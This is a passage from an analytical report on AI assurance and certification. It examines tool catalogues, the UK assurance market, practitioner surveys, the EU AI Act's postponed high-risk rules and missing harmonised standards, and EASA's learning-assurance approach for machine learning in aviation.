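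People can also submit tools by hand. The OECD defines a tool here as any instrument, method or resource that helps to carry out its AI principles, such as risk management guidelines or educational material. Standards also count, and Khullar announced in *AI Standards Hub makes its AI standards available on the OECD Catalogue* that a British database of standards would supply entries. The OECD promises to vet submissions before publishing them, yet a disclaimer on the site describes the listed tools as "not vetted or endorsed" by the OECD. Presumably its staff check whether a submission belongs in the catalogue and leave users to judge whether it works.

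The British government's portfolio of AI assurance techniques is a collection of case studies showing how organisations have used them. The case studies can help a company choose a technique, but they are not evidence that the technique's results predicted anything.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, keeps a catalogue that is much closer to certification. Its *Regulatory Science Tools Catalog* contains peer-reviewed methods and data sets from the agency's own engineering laboratories, for cases where no standard or FDA-qualified tool exists yet. The FDA warns that it has not evaluated whether any of these tools suits a specific use. A company that wants to rely on one can ask the agency for feedback before applying for approval.

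Each tool in the catalogue covers an area where the agency had nothing recognised to offer, so the catalogue also shows where accepted tools were missing. Even a tool from the agency's own laboratories does not count as accepted until someone justifies its use in a particular application.

One entry, a set of CT scans of the heads of 100 healthy children, shows how narrow such a tool can be. The FDA offers it as a reference for developing and assessing devices, particularly AI devices. If a device for detecting head injuries raised no false alarms on the 100 scans, its maker could use the formula for trials without a failure to claim a false-alarm rate below about 3% for similar children. But the maker would learn nothing about how often the device misses an injury, because none of these children has one.

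BioWorld's *US FDA jumps feet first into particulars of AI oversight* reports that the agency sees a shortage of "robust evaluation methods" for AI products. This complaint deserves more weight than most because the FDA has to decide whether to approve products, whereas a company may be seeking approval or selling a solution. The agency's laboratories have some stake in the complaint, since their job is to develop such methods.

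Few studies have checked whether catalogued tools are effective. Berman and colleagues reviewed the evaluation of responsible-AI tools in 2024 and called for more such studies, according to Ojewale and colleagues. The World Privacy Forum, an American research group, published a review in 2023 of the tools that governments use to govern AI. According to *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024), a report from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), the review's main finding was that more than 38% of the tools "mention, recommend, or incorporate problematic metrics" that could cause harm.

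A year later, DSIT's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) reworded this to say that as many as 38% of AI governance tools may "utilise" such metrics. The change in wording matters because a guide that mentions a bad metric is a lesser problem than a program that calculates with it. The percentage also applies to the governance tools that the Forum examined, so it is not the share of industrial test tools that fail. It does show that an official recommendation is a poor substitute for validation. Ojewale and colleagues, citing the same investigation, note that official guidance often suggests explanation tools such as SHAP.

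### Counting sellers

Market figures are another kind of inventory, of firms instead of tools. The 2024 report from DSIT estimates that 524 firms sold AI assurance in the UK, employed about 12,600 people to do so, and added £1.01 billion to the economy. The consultancy Frontier Economics did the analysis. People quote the total often, but the breakdown is more informative:

- 225 were AI developers that also sold assurance.
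- 182 were diversified firms with other lines of business.
- 84 specialised in AI assurance, and most of these were small. Together they accounted for £0.36 billion of the total.
- 33 were companies that had adopted AI and did assurance in-house.

The largest group is therefore companies that build AI themselves. DSIT attributes this to developers having access to the inner workings of their own models, which outsiders usually lack. These companies may be good at testing, but an assessor who needs independent evidence will want to know whose models they tested.

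DSIT separates the firms' technical tools for assessing AI systems from their advice, training and help with procedures. The value of £1.01 billion covers both groups, and the report doesn't break it down. A company could therefore spend heavily in this market on a risk policy and board training without getting any test results. The specialised firms' main customers are in financial services, life sciences and pharmaceuticals.

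The British Standards Institution (BSI) offers a service, described in DSIT's roadmap, that is closer to what a model owner needs. BSI examines algorithms, models and data sets to verify independently that a system performs as intended. It uses an international standard to measure bias consistently. That is useful for hiring software, but a standard on bias does not specify how often a camera may fail to detect a worker.

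The number of sellers has probably risen since 2024. In the neighbouring market for AI security, the UK government's *Mapping of the AI and software security services market* reports an increase from 66 British providers in a 2025 study to 111 in a 2026 one. Faster growth in supply would help companies that can't find a supplier, but it wouldn't show that the suppliers' methods work, and DSIT calls the quality of the goods and services on sale unclear. The department also has a stake in the figures, because it aims to make Britain a leading exporter of assurance. Its roadmap forecasts a market of more than £18.8 billion by 2035 if barriers to AI adoption fall. Its report from the year before put the potential at £6.53 billion if growth continued at its recent rate.

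### What users and practitioners report

The British government has asked several times about obstacles to using AI assurance. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), a government unit that DSIT later renamed, published *Industry temperature check* in 2022. The report draws on two meetings with a minister, a symposium with the trade body techUK, interviews, and an online survey of 41 people in recruitment, finance and automated vehicles. Survey respondents were asked to pick the three most pressing barriers to using assurance techniques and standards in their sector.

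With 41 respondents across three sectors, a "high priority" rating may depend on a dozen or so answers. If the sectors were of equal size, one person's answer would shift a sector's result by about seven percentage points. CDEI acknowledges that its recruitment sample was smaller than those for the other two sectors.

The list of possible answers is a bigger limitation. The published results cover 13 barriers, including cost, not knowing which techniques exist, and a lack of skills, guidance or demand. These answers could reveal problems of access and acceptance, but none of them covers the belief that no suitable technique exists or that the available ones give unreliable results.

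Respondents in the vehicle sector rated "relevant standards not available" as a high-priority barrier. CDEI inferred that they didn't know the standards, since one public database already listed more than 175 for connected and automated driving. That explanation is plausible, and the same respondents also reported low awareness of standards. But they may have meant that none of those standards covered the learned component they had to approve. CDEI could have distinguished between the two explanations by asking each respondent which standard was missing and for which part of the vehicle.

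For its 2024 report, DSIT had the research firm DG Cities survey 1,347 business leaders in seven industries and interview 30 more in the same three sectors as before. The survey covered leaders whose organisations already used AI, according to DG Cities' *AI assurance taxonomies*. Only 44% were comfortable demonstrating that their systems complied with UK regulations. One of the main reasons leaders gave for not being comfortable was a limited understanding of what assurance involves.

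Nearly all of them knew of risk assessments (98%) and performance testing (94%). Fewer knew of conformity assessments (61%), model cards, which are short documents describing a model (37%), or red teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful outputs (35%). People who have heard of a method may not be able to use it. But if a company knows of performance testing and is still uncomfortable about compliance, it may not know which result would satisfy the regulator. Being unaware of tests is probably not the problem. An interviewee from the vehicle industry asked what "safe" means for an autonomous vehicle, which is a question about the requirement that no tool can resolve.

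DSIT's 2025 roadmap lists four obstacles for firms that assure other companies' AI: unclear quality, a shortage of skills, poor access to information about the systems, and too little joint research on new methods. Companies may refuse to share training data for commercial reasons, and some keep such poor records that they can't share the information. The government responded with a consortium to develop the profession and an £11 million fund for new assurance methods. It decided against certifying assurance processes for now, partly because a certificate could suggest agreement on good practice where none exists. The roadmap doesn't cover certification of AI products, so it is of limited help to someone who needs a product approved.

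The consortium was still working on these problems a year later. techUK's *One year on* announced discussions about how developers and assurance firms should share information with each other and what the fund should pay for as it opened.

In the interviews mentioned earlier, Groves and colleagues found that the 15 practitioners and experts agreed on the purpose of assurance but not on which activities it consists of. Interviewees said that many methods of evaluating and auditing older systems that make predictions are reasonably well established, at least for known risks such as bias, but that generative AI has developed faster than the methods for assessing it. They also complained that some standards only cover whether an organisation has, for example, carried out an impact assessment, and don't help an assessor judge whether it was any good.

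The interviews took place between November 2024 and February 2025. Interviewees came from auditing firms, model evaluators, standards bodies and providers of training or certification. The two organisations behind the study are non-profits, but several interviewees would gain customers if assurance became a recognised profession. Their doubts about their own field are more persuasive because voicing such doubts tends to put off customers.

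*Certification of AI-Based Aviation Systems* (2026), a study from the University of the Witwatersrand in Johannesburg that had no external funding, has the participants closest to industrial certification. Its six interviewees were an avionics engineer on military aircraft, a certification specialist, a safety practitioner, a manager of verification projects, an academic and a machine-learning engineer. The researchers found them through professional networks and asked how current standards "address (or fail to address)" AI, what evidence would be enough for certification, and which technical, organisational or cultural barriers stood in the way.

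All six engineers said that existing standards offer no specific guidance for adaptive AI. Even if the researchers had picked them at random, we could conclude only that more than about 60% of such engineers agree, at 95% confidence. Interviews like these are better for identifying problems than for measuring how common they are.

The interviewees listed "a lack of verification tools" alongside a shortage of people with knowledge of several fields and cultural resistance among conservative engineers. The study doesn't report which tools any of them looked for, or for what products. Its discussion suggests a more specific complaint, that tools for adversarial testing and for explanations exist but are immature and don't connect to the software that aerospace engineers already trust. If so, the problem is the tools' validity and qualification, which a new catalogue wouldn't solve.

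Interviewees said that project leaders sometimes avoid AI altogether and use conventional logic so that the product will pass certification. This is stronger evidence than any stated opinion, because these companies acted on their belief that certification was out of reach by giving up a design. The belief could still be mistaken, and in some cases conventional logic may have been the better choice.

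### Why there can be many tools and many complaints

The complaints from these surveys point to different gaps, and few of them are about missing software.

| Complaint | Source | Likeliest gap |
|---|---|---|
| Companies won't share data or access to their models | Auditors interviewed by Ojewale and colleagues; firms consulted by DSIT | Access |
| Too few people have the right skills | CDEI, DSIT and the aviation interviews | Access |
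| Relevant standards are not available | Vehicle sector, in the survey by CDEI | Acceptance, or ignorance of existing standards |
| Popular methods may not measure what users think | Auditors interviewed by Ojewale and colleagues | Validity |
| Robust evaluation methods are scarce | The FDA, according to BioWorld | Existence or validity |
| Verification tools are lacking | *Certification of AI-Based Aviation Systems* | Unclear without a product and a requirement |

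General tools are plentiful because they are easy to share. The robot company can download a program that calculates how often its camera misses people, since the calculation is a simple division. But it also needs recordings of people kneeling, carrying boxes and walking into view in its own factories, with every position accurately marked, and an assessor's agreement that those recordings are representative. A catalogue of shared tools can't include these more expensive parts of the evidence, because they are specific to one product in one place.

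A test that is valid in one setting may not be valid in another, so each new use of a tool requires more validation, even though the catalogue lists the tool only once. With 390 tools and, say, 20 industrial uses, there would be 7,800 combinations. Most would make no sense, but validating even 1% of them would require 78 separate studies.

The conflict between the counts and the surveys looks worse because "tool" is used loosely. Ojewale and colleagues count a statement of principles as a tool, which makes the supply look larger. The shortage also seems larger when an auditor wishes for a tool to make companies hand over data, or when a manager who lacks trained staff reports a lack of tools. Adding a thousand entries to a catalogue would not help either of them.

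Some complaints come from not knowing which tools are available, and a catalogue helps with those. Auditors told Ojewale and colleagues that they struggled to find tools and wanted help choosing between them. One suggested giving tools expiry dates so that nobody would keep using them after they became inaccurate. A catalogue would be more useful for certification if each entry also listed the product on which the tool was validated, the error rate found, and any regulator that had accepted the result.

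### Whose experience the samples reflect

Outside auditors often can't see a company's model or its data, and may not even know that the company uses the model. A manufacturer that trained its own model has both the model and the data, and wants to know what to do with them. The auditors' complaints about access therefore apply to industry mainly where a company bought its model from a vendor. Their doubts about methods are more likely to apply, because a method that gives auditors misleading explanations gives them to manufacturers too.

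Software firms' answers are also a doubtful guide to whether high-risk industries have enough tools. These firms can usually correct a product after release, and most uses don't require an authority's approval first. Such a firm may reasonably consider a benchmark and a monitoring dashboard enough, but an aircraft maker with the same two tools could not apply for a certificate.

Even the industrial respondents are an uneven selection, which may leave out both the worst and the best cases. A company that dropped its learned component at the design stage has no reason to hire an auditor or answer a survey on assurance, and one that got approval without much trouble has little reason to attend a meeting about barriers. Nobody knows which omission is larger, and a bigger sample from the same networks wouldn't correct either one.

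A more informative survey would start from applications for certification. Aviation authorities and notified bodies know which companies have approached them with a learned component, including those that later withdrew. A researcher could ask each company what the product was, which requirement caused difficulty, what evidence the company offered and why the assessor found it insufficient, then ask the assessor the same questions. If the company blamed a missing tool and the assessor blamed an unrepresentative test set, an inventory of tools could not show whether the company was right.

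## Missing standards and the postponed EU rules for high-risk AI

In July 2026, the European Union postponed the AI Act's main duties for high-risk systems, largely because the standards and assessors companies were supposed to rely on were not ready. The EU specified what was missing, so anyone could check its claim, whereas most complaints in surveys are less specific. The shortage's implications for tests are less clear.

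### How a system becomes high-risk

The AI Act treats a system as high-risk because of either the product it belongs to or what people use it for. In the first case, the system must be a product covered by the EU laws listed in Annex I of the Act, or a safety component of one, and those laws must require a third-party conformity assessment of the product.

The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), narrowed the meaning of "safety component". For example, a model that keeps lift doors from closing on somebody is a safety component because its purpose is to prevent injury, but one that only shortens waiting times counts only if its failure would endanger people.

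The Act applies directly to products under Section A of Annex I, which include medical devices, lifts and pressure equipment. Section B covers aircraft, road vehicles and trains, and the amendment moved machinery there too. For Section B products, the EU is supposed to write comparable requirements into each industry's own law. Missing AI Act standards therefore affect a maker of diagnostic software directly, but an aircraft maker only indirectly.

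The other route depends on the system's use, and Annex III lists uses such as hiring, credit scoring, policing, border control and the operation of critical infrastructure. A provider can avoid the high-risk duties if its system poses no significant risk, for example because the system does only a narrow procedural task. The provider has to document that judgement.

### When a maker may assess itself

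Many high-risk systems never need an outside assessor, and for some the answer depends on whether harmonised standards exist.

| System | Who assesses it | If there is no harmonised standard |
|---|---|---|
| Annex III uses other than biometrics, such as hiring | The maker | The maker still does, using methods it has to justify |
| Biometric systems, such as remote face recognition | The maker, if it fully applied harmonised standards; otherwise a notified body | A notified body must do it |
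| Section A products whose own law lets makers who follow standards assess themselves | The maker, if it also applied standards covering all the AI Act's requirements; otherwise a notified body | A notified body must do it |
| Section A products that always need an outside assessor, such as most diagnostic software | A notified body | A notified body still does, without an agreed yardstick |
| Section B products, such as aircraft | Whoever the industry's own law specifies | No direct effect |

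A shortage of standards therefore creates more work for notified bodies, which is unfortunate if those are scarce as well.

Harmonised standards matter this much because, since 1985, EU legislators have set "essential requirements" in product law and left the technical details to standards. The AI Act, for example, requires an appropriate level of accuracy but gives no number. In a reply to an inquiry into the process, the European Commission explains that it requests a standard, reviews the result and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. Following the standard creates a presumption of compliance only after that citation.

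### From the first request to the new dates

In May 2023, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations that develop European standards, to write standards for high-risk AI. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives the first deadline as April 2025, which CEN and CENELEC missed. In June 2025, the Commission updated the request and moved the deadline to August, which they also missed.

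The committee had little time to meet either deadline. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, completed the Act in June 2024, about ten months before the first deadline. The second deadline came two months after the updated request.

In February 2025, about a dozen Commission officials reviewed all the drafts and found fault mainly with the level of detail in the technical requirements, how the standards fitted together, and their structure and scope. According to Longterm Wiki, CEN and CENELEC adopted exceptional measures in October 2025 to finish the standards by the end of 2026, such as publishing a draft directly after a favourable vote at the public comment stage.

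On 19 November 2025, the Commission proposed to start the high-risk rules only once it had confirmed that standards or other support tools were available. Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates instead.

| | Uses in Annex III | Products in Annex I |
|---|---|---|
| Original start | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
| Commission's proposal | 6 months after it confirms readiness, and by 2 December 2027 at the latest | 12 months after it confirms readiness, and by 2 August 2028 at the latest |
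| Final law | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The legislators thus kept the Commission's latest dates but removed the possibility of an earlier start. Under the proposal, the rules for Annex III would have started sooner if the Commission had confirmed readiness before June 2027. Now the date no longer depends on whether the Commission thinks the tools are good enough, so companies know when their duties begin, but those duties will begin even if the standards are still missing.

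Industry groups disagreed about when the rules for high-risk AI should start. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing for members of the European Parliament, reports that the technology association CCIA Europe asked for the two dates that became law. SME United, which represents small businesses, wanted to tie the start to standards and official guidance. Two telecommunications associations wanted the rules to start a full year after the standards were in place.

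The regulation is dated 8 July 2026. It took effect on 27 July, six days before the duties for Annex III would have started.

### The evidence for the delay

EU legislators give their reasons for a law in its recitals, the numbered paragraphs at the start. In recital 2, they blamed the "delayed preparation of standards" and delays in setting up national governance and conformity assessment, which had made compliance more burdensome than expected. In recital 40, they added that guidance and "common specifications" were late. The Commission can write these specifications itself if standards are missing or inadequate, and following them creates the same presumption of compliance.

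The mention of common specifications is odd because the Commission wrote in the same reply, from February 2026, that it was not planning to develop any. It preferred standards because they reflect a consensus of industry and society. It said it might issue guidance to fill the gaps and would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate. The Commission had a legal way to reduce the acceptance gap itself and chose not to use it. That choice may have been sensible, since a small group of officials might not write better technical rules than a large committee, but it means the shortage was partly within the EU's control.

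Much of the remaining evidence came from consultations, which Niestadt describes as quite brief. The main call for evidence on the wider digital package ran for four weeks in September and October 2025. Most respondents supported simpler rules. Several business representatives asked for a later start, while charities, campaign groups and members of the public disputed the need for a delay. Small and medium-sized companies asked for support tools, guidance and simpler compliance rather than changes in the law.

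Like the surveys of tool users, these consultations show what people wanted and found difficult. They are weak evidence that companies couldn't comply, and the recitals don't mention any company that tried and failed. But the lack of standards was a matter of public record, since anyone can check whether the Official Journal cites one.

The Commission did not carry out a separate impact assessment, saying its amendments were "technical in nature". It estimated that the new timetable would save businesses between €68 million and €204 million. It also conceded that several compliance costs could be higher than it had estimated when it first proposed the Act. This estimate of savings leaves out any harm the rules would have prevented during the extra months, so it cannot show that the delay was worthwhile.

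### What is ready

According to Digital Policy Alert, EN 18286 took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October 2026, after the Commission cited it in the Official Journal. It is the first harmonised standard for the AI Act. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as requirements and guidance for the quality management systems of organisations that provide AI systems. It is not specific to any industry.

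The Act requires every provider of a high-risk AI system to have an orderly way of developing, checking and documenting its AI systems, and EN 18286 covers this duty. A company that follows the standard is legally presumed to meet that duty alone, and the presumption does not extend to the accuracy of its software.

The request covers ten subjects in all:

- quality management, where EN 18286 is now in place
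- risk management
- the quality and governance of data sets
- record-keeping
- transparency
- human oversight
- accuracy
- robustness
- cybersecurity
- conformity assessment

The European Parliamentary Research Service lists every standard except the one for quality management as still in development in October 2026. CEN and CENELEC aim to finish by the end of this year, but a finished standard must still pass the Commission's review. Longterm Wiki reports that EN 18286 went out for public comment on 30 October 2025, so even the first and fastest standard took almost a year to get from that stage to citation.

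More standards will have to follow. The amended Act requires the Commission to request further documents that combine the AI Act's requirements with those of individual product laws, so that a device maker doesn't have to work through two overlapping sets. The Commission had not requested any standards for general-purpose models by October. It refers developers of these models to a code of practice, but following the code does not create a presumption of compliance.

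#### Notified bodies

The supply of assessors is harder to measure. A country first has to name an authority, which then examines testing organisations and designates those that qualify as notified bodies. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?*, a study of how countries chose their authorities, found that most countries were behind schedule a week before the deadline of 2 August 2025. Legislators confirmed in 2026 that the delays had continued, but the recitals do not state how many notified bodies countries had designated under the AI Act. A count would be more useful if it also showed which kinds of system each body may assess, since a body qualified only for face recognition would not help a hospital supplier.

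As a temporary solution, the European Union lets notified bodies that already assess products under Section A, such as medical devices, also assess the AI in them. Their earlier designation must have included a check of their independence and competence against specified parts of the AI Act. They have until 28 January 2028 to apply for full designation, and a single application can cover both the AI Act and the product law.

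This should help most with products that already have experienced assessors. According to the recitals, however, the temporary power lasts 18 months from 27 July 2026, so it would expire about six months before the duties for products begin. The article itself sets only the deadline for applying and does not clearly end the power. A body that applies just before the deadline may still be waiting for its designation when manufacturers start to need it.

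### Does a missing standard mean a missing test?

Without harmonised standards, makers have no officially recognised way to show that they meet most of the Act's requirements. Notified bodies are also scarce, which makes it harder to get a system assessed. Valid tests could exist despite both problems.

A standard can be missing for years even when plenty of methods exist, as happened with quality management. Companies had run quality management systems for decades before the AI Act, and ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI, had been available since December 2023. A harmonised standard on the subject still took 41 months from the first request. The European Commission had considered using ISO/IEC 42001 but rejected it, because its definition of "risk" and its goals for a management system differ fundamentally from those in the Act.

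The standards for accuracy and robustness may be delayed because committee members disagree about scope or wording, or because no available test predicts how a system will behave in use. The faults that officials found in February 2025 fit both explanations. Poor structure is a drafting problem, but the wrong level of technical detail could mean that the committee had no reliable test to specify. It is unclear from the Commission's summary whether the drafts were too vague or too detailed.

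A general standard would also struggle to set a single permitted error rate, because it has to cover both systems that sort job applications and systems that look for tumours. It could describe how makers should choose a measure, estimate its uncertainty and justify a limit. That would improve on the Act's general wording, but the maker and the assessor would still have to agree on a number for each product. The next step would be a standard for one kind of product, written by people who understand the consequences of its failures.

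#### Drafts behind closed doors

Most of the committee's work is confidential, so outsiders have trouble determining the reason for the delay. Under CEN and CENELEC rules, working documents stay within the bodies cooperating on them, and participants may not reveal who said what. Anyone can comment on a draft at the public stage, but by then the committee has already chosen between methods. The delay would suggest a validity gap if the minutes showed that experts had tried several robustness tests and found them unreliable, but it would be weak evidence of one if they showed arguments about who should pay for testing.

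The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory complained about this secrecy in July 2025. It argued that the public should know who writes harmonised standards because they become part of EU law, and that large companies dominate the work. The Commission answered that it holds no official statistics on who takes part, but pointed to a questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts together made up more than half of the committee's experts. That is some evidence against the claim that large companies dominate, although it doesn't show who has time to write the drafts.

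The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) gives the outcome of the inquiry, dated 25 November. The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, found no maladministration and considered the Commission's review of finished standards meaningful. But she encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more openness and suggested how to achieve it. More openness would help engineers as well as campaigners, because a record of rejected test methods would save others from trying them again.

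#### When the standards arrive

A cited standard would close the acceptance gap even if its tests were poor. The Commission's checklist for reviewing standards requires tests to be reproducible and appropriate for showing compliance objectively. These criteria are sensible, but neither requires the committee to show that a good test result predicts good performance in use. If a standard accepted neuron coverage as evidence of thorough testing, two laboratories could reproduce the same measurement and the maker would gain the legal presumption of conformity, even though experiments have found that coverage is a poor guide to defects.

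A less noticed part of the amendment could produce better evidence by letting makers of Section A products test high-risk AI in real conditions before selling it. The Act had previously provided for such tests only under Annex III. Countries may also allow them for Section B products, including machinery, if they first adopt a framework with safeguards. The robot company could run its factory trial under such a framework. Running trials like this for a year would help assessors more than waiting that long for a document.

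### Was the delay justified?

The case for postponement is strongest where the law requires a notified body. Without one, a maker cannot legally sell its product, even if the product is safe and the maker has prepared good evidence.

There is also a reasonable case for helping companies that assess themselves. A small firm could spend heavily on its own interpretation of "appropriate" accuracy and then find a year later that the official standard measures something else. Authorities in different countries might also judge the same evidence differently. The European Economic and Social Committee, an official advisory body of employers, workers and other groups, broadly supported matching the deadlines to the standards.

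Critics replied that the delay would weaken public protection. The consumer organisation BEUC objected to the later start, and civil society groups and trade unions had urged the Commission not to reopen the Act at all. The amended Act's grace period strengthens their objection, because it exempts any system already on the market when the duties begin until its design changes significantly. The exemption also covers new units of the same model. A company that starts selling diagnostic software in July 2028 could keep selling the same version for years without meeting the Act's high-risk requirements. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless.

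Postponing the AI Act does less damage where existing law already regulates the product. The diagnostic software would still need approval under medical device law, which requires evidence of safety and performance. Hiring software must comply with anti-discrimination and data protection law, but it needs no comparable approval before sale, so the postponement removes more protection for job applicants than for patients.

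Critics can also argue that the EU rewarded slowness. Companies that benefit from the postponement help write the standards whose lateness justified it. This gives them an incentive to stall, although the short deadlines and unfinished law are enough to explain much of the delay even if nobody did. The fixed dates remove some of the incentive, because late standards no longer postpone the duties automatically. Companies could still ask for another extension in 2027 and cite this one as a precedent.

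The evidence supported a narrower postponement than the one legislators adopted. It justified more time for products and biometric systems that could not get an assessor. But the uses listed in Annex III got the longer delay, 16 months compared with 12 for products, even though most makers of Annex III systems assess their own systems. The EU also postponed duties that depend very little on test methods, such as keeping logs and, for some users, assessing a system's effects on people's rights before using it. Companies could have started on these duties in August 2026 while the committee was still deciding how to measure accuracy.

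## What industry safety standards ask for and leave open

The AI Act applies to aircraft, road vehicles and machinery mainly through each industry's own law, so assessors in these industries look first to their own standards. Comparing a standard's requirements with the methods that regulators recognise shows which requirements have no recognised method. The comparison can't establish whether a competent team could meet those requirements anyway, since there may be no recognised method simply because nobody has proposed one.

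Aviation offers the most to compare, since EASA has divided the work of assuring a learned component into dozens of separate objectives.

### Learning assurance, step by step

In March 2024, EASA published Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning, a 283-page guide. Its approach, called learning assurance, consists of planned steps that give adequate confidence that developers have found and corrected the errors in a learning process, and that the component will also work on new inputs. For many objectives, EASA adds an "anticipated" means of compliance, which it expects to accept later.

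The guide is not law, but EASA can make such guidance binding on a particular project. EASA's *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning based Systems* (2022), a special condition for small aeroplanes, requires applicants to meet every applicable objective in the concept paper's first issue. It had no associated means of compliance, so applicants had to propose their own ways to meet those objectives.

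Engineers often draw ordinary development as a V that runs down from system requirements to code, then back up through tests to the finished system. EASA adds another V for the learned part, making a W. Durand and colleagues' example of a camera that finds a runway shows what this involves.

**Operational design domain.** The applicant first describes where and when pilots will use the whole system, then derives an operational design domain for the machine-learning model. This domain adds conditions that matter only to the model, such as image contrast or blur from vibration. It is usually narrower than the system's, so pilots might fly in fog even though the model isn't required to work in it. EASA expects the list of conditions to come from industry standards, but the main standard is unfinished. A review of the documents alone would record this as a gap, but *Formulating a Learning Assurance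 Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), from the German Aerospace Center, presents a method for defining these domains because developers get no further guidance on them.

**Data.** The applicant writes requirements for the data, including its accuracy, origin and label quality, then collects pictures and divides them into three sets. Developers use the training and validation sets to build the model and keep the test set for checking it. For safety-related uses, the test set must not share any pictures with the other two. If the model fails its test and developers try to improve it, they may need a new test set because they have learned something from the old one.

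The applicant must also show that the data are complete and representative. One way to check completeness is to divide each operating condition into ranges and count the pictures in each combination of ranges. Ten conditions with five ranges each give almost 9.8 million combinations (5^10). Many would be impossible or irrelevant, but somebody has to decide which. EASA concedes that applicants must assess completeness case by case, using several methods and a lot of expert judgement.

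Well-established statistical tests can check part of the representativeness requirement by comparing the altitudes or times of day in the data with those in real flights. These tests are not enough for the images themselves, because nobody can list every background that might appear behind a runway.

Before training, the applicant records the type of model, the training procedure and the results it expects. Afterwards, it documents how the model's errors changed during training and shows that it can reproduce the process. EASA doesn't accept models that continue to learn in service.

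The hardest objective at this stage is to put a number on generalisation, meaning how much worse the model might do in operation than it did in development. Statistical learning theory offers a formula. Let G be the gap between the two error rates, n the number of training pictures, and d the VC dimension, which measures how complicated a pattern a type of model can fit. With probability of at least 1 − δ:

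G < √[(d × ln(2n/d) + ln(1/δ)) / n]

Suppose d and n are both one million. At 95% confidence, the formula gives a limit of 0.83, so a model with no errors in training might still be wrong 83% of the time in use. To lower the limit to 0.01, the developer would need about 124 billion pictures. EASA acknowledges that for large models such as neural networks, the limits are often too loose to help "without an unreasonable amount of training data".

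The agency's interim solution is to calculate the limit from a large test set instead, which makes the model's complexity irrelevant. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 15,000 independent test pictures, which an applicant could collect, are enough to limit the gap to one percentage point at 95% confidence. But a percentage point is far too coarse if the permitted rate is one missed runway in 10,000 approaches, and the calculation is valid only if the pictures are a fair sample of real approaches. This objective therefore has a workable method only for modest targets.

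**Verification of the trained model.** The applicant runs the test set, checks each requirement, and examines whether small disturbances change the model's answers anywhere in the operational design domain. It also tests the model in bad weather, on inputs from outside the domain, and on adversarial examples. EASA considers formal methods promising for the robustness tests but notes that they evaluate only small regions around particular inputs.

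**Implementation.** Engineers then freeze the model, convert it to a format the aircraft's computer can run, and adjust its arithmetic. EASA expects its existing software guidance to cover most of this work, since the converted model is an ordinary program with a large table of numbers. This is the clearest case in aviation of a requirement with an accepted method for meeting it.

The hardware is less straightforward because existing guidance covers several kinds of custom chip but not graphics processors, which run most large networks. Tasks on a graphics processor can interfere with one another in complicated ways, and their timing may vary. EASA says these chips will need their own guidance. A company can sometimes avoid the problem by choosing a smaller network and a chip that existing guidance covers.

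**Verification on the target hardware.** Finally, the applicant repeats the test set on the flight computer, then tests the component with its real sensors and neighbouring systems. A mathematical library that rounds differently from the one used in training could change some outputs. The applicant must explain any difference and confirm that the tests were complete.

EASA asks applicants to evaluate performance across all pairs of operating conditions. In the example with ten conditions and five ranges, there are 45 pairs with 25 combinations each, or 1,125 in total, which is much more manageable than 9.8 million. But testing every pair does not guarantee that anyone has tested a particular combination of three conditions. A camera might work with any two of low sun, a wet runway and a dirty lens, yet fail when all three occur together.

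### What EASA won't accept yet

EASA will initially accept supervised learning only at levels C and D, the two lowest integrity levels with safety requirements, because some methods for meeting the most demanding objectives are missing. It limits unsupervised learning, in which the training examples have no labels, to level D. The runway camera could therefore qualify for a function whose failure would be major, but not for one whose failure would be hazardous or catastrophic. Applicants also can't argue that the design of the surrounding system justifies a lower level for parts of the learned component. Where they can't fully explain how a model works, EASA expects them to reduce the remaining risk in other ways.

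A model owner that buys a trained model must check whether the original purpose and operating conditions match the new ones, whether the licence allows the use, and whether adequate technical documents exist. It also faces an access gap, because it can't meet EASA's requirements on data origin and label quality without the vendor's training data.

Lanzi, Spiller and colleagues describe the supply of methods more positively. In *HUCAN*, a European project on certifying automation for air traffic management, they left learning assurance out of their toolbox of methods because of the "wealth" of recent ones elsewhere. But they refer readers first to EASA's guidance, in which the agency admits that some methods are immature. An objective can have many methods without any being good enough for level A. Lanzi and colleagues also found no standard way to bring certification goals into successive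 stages of development, so a research team may discover an unmet requirement only after settling the design.

### EASA's rulemaking and the AI levels

EASA began turning the guidance into rules on 10 November 2025, when it published the draft NPA 2025-07. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that the draft covers supervised and unsupervised learning at AI Levels 1 and 2. These levels describe how much authority people give the system and are separate from the integrity levels.

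| AI level | Division of work | Possible example | In NPA 2025-07? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The system informs or advises, and a person decides and acts | Suggesting a cruising altitude | Yes |
| 2 | The system can choose and carry out actions while a person oversees it and can override it | Steering along a taxiway while the pilot watches | Yes |
| 3 | The system has full authority, and a person monitors it remotely or not at all | A drone that avoids other traffic on its own | No |

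A Level 1 system can still be critical. If pilots have only seconds to act on a warning and no other source of information, a wrong warning might be catastrophic even though a person makes the decision.

The draft leaves reinforcement learning, knowledge-based systems, hybrid systems and generative AI for later, so a company that wants to put a large language model in a safety function can't rely on it. A reinforcement learning model learns by trial and error, earning rewards for good results. It has no labelled examples for a reviewer to inspect, so much of the evidence would have to come from the simulator in which it trained. With generative models, many answers to the same request may be acceptable, and somebody has to define which ones are.

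EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to write the general framework into the rules for each part of aviation, such as aircraft design, air traffic management and aerodromes. A paper that EASA (2026) presented to aviation authorities from Asia and the Pacific in September lists the agency's recent work but not this proposal. On 10 September, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) described the agency as moving toward requirements for each part of aviation. In autumn 2026, applicants therefore had a draft of the general framework but no published draft of the changes to the rules for their own product.

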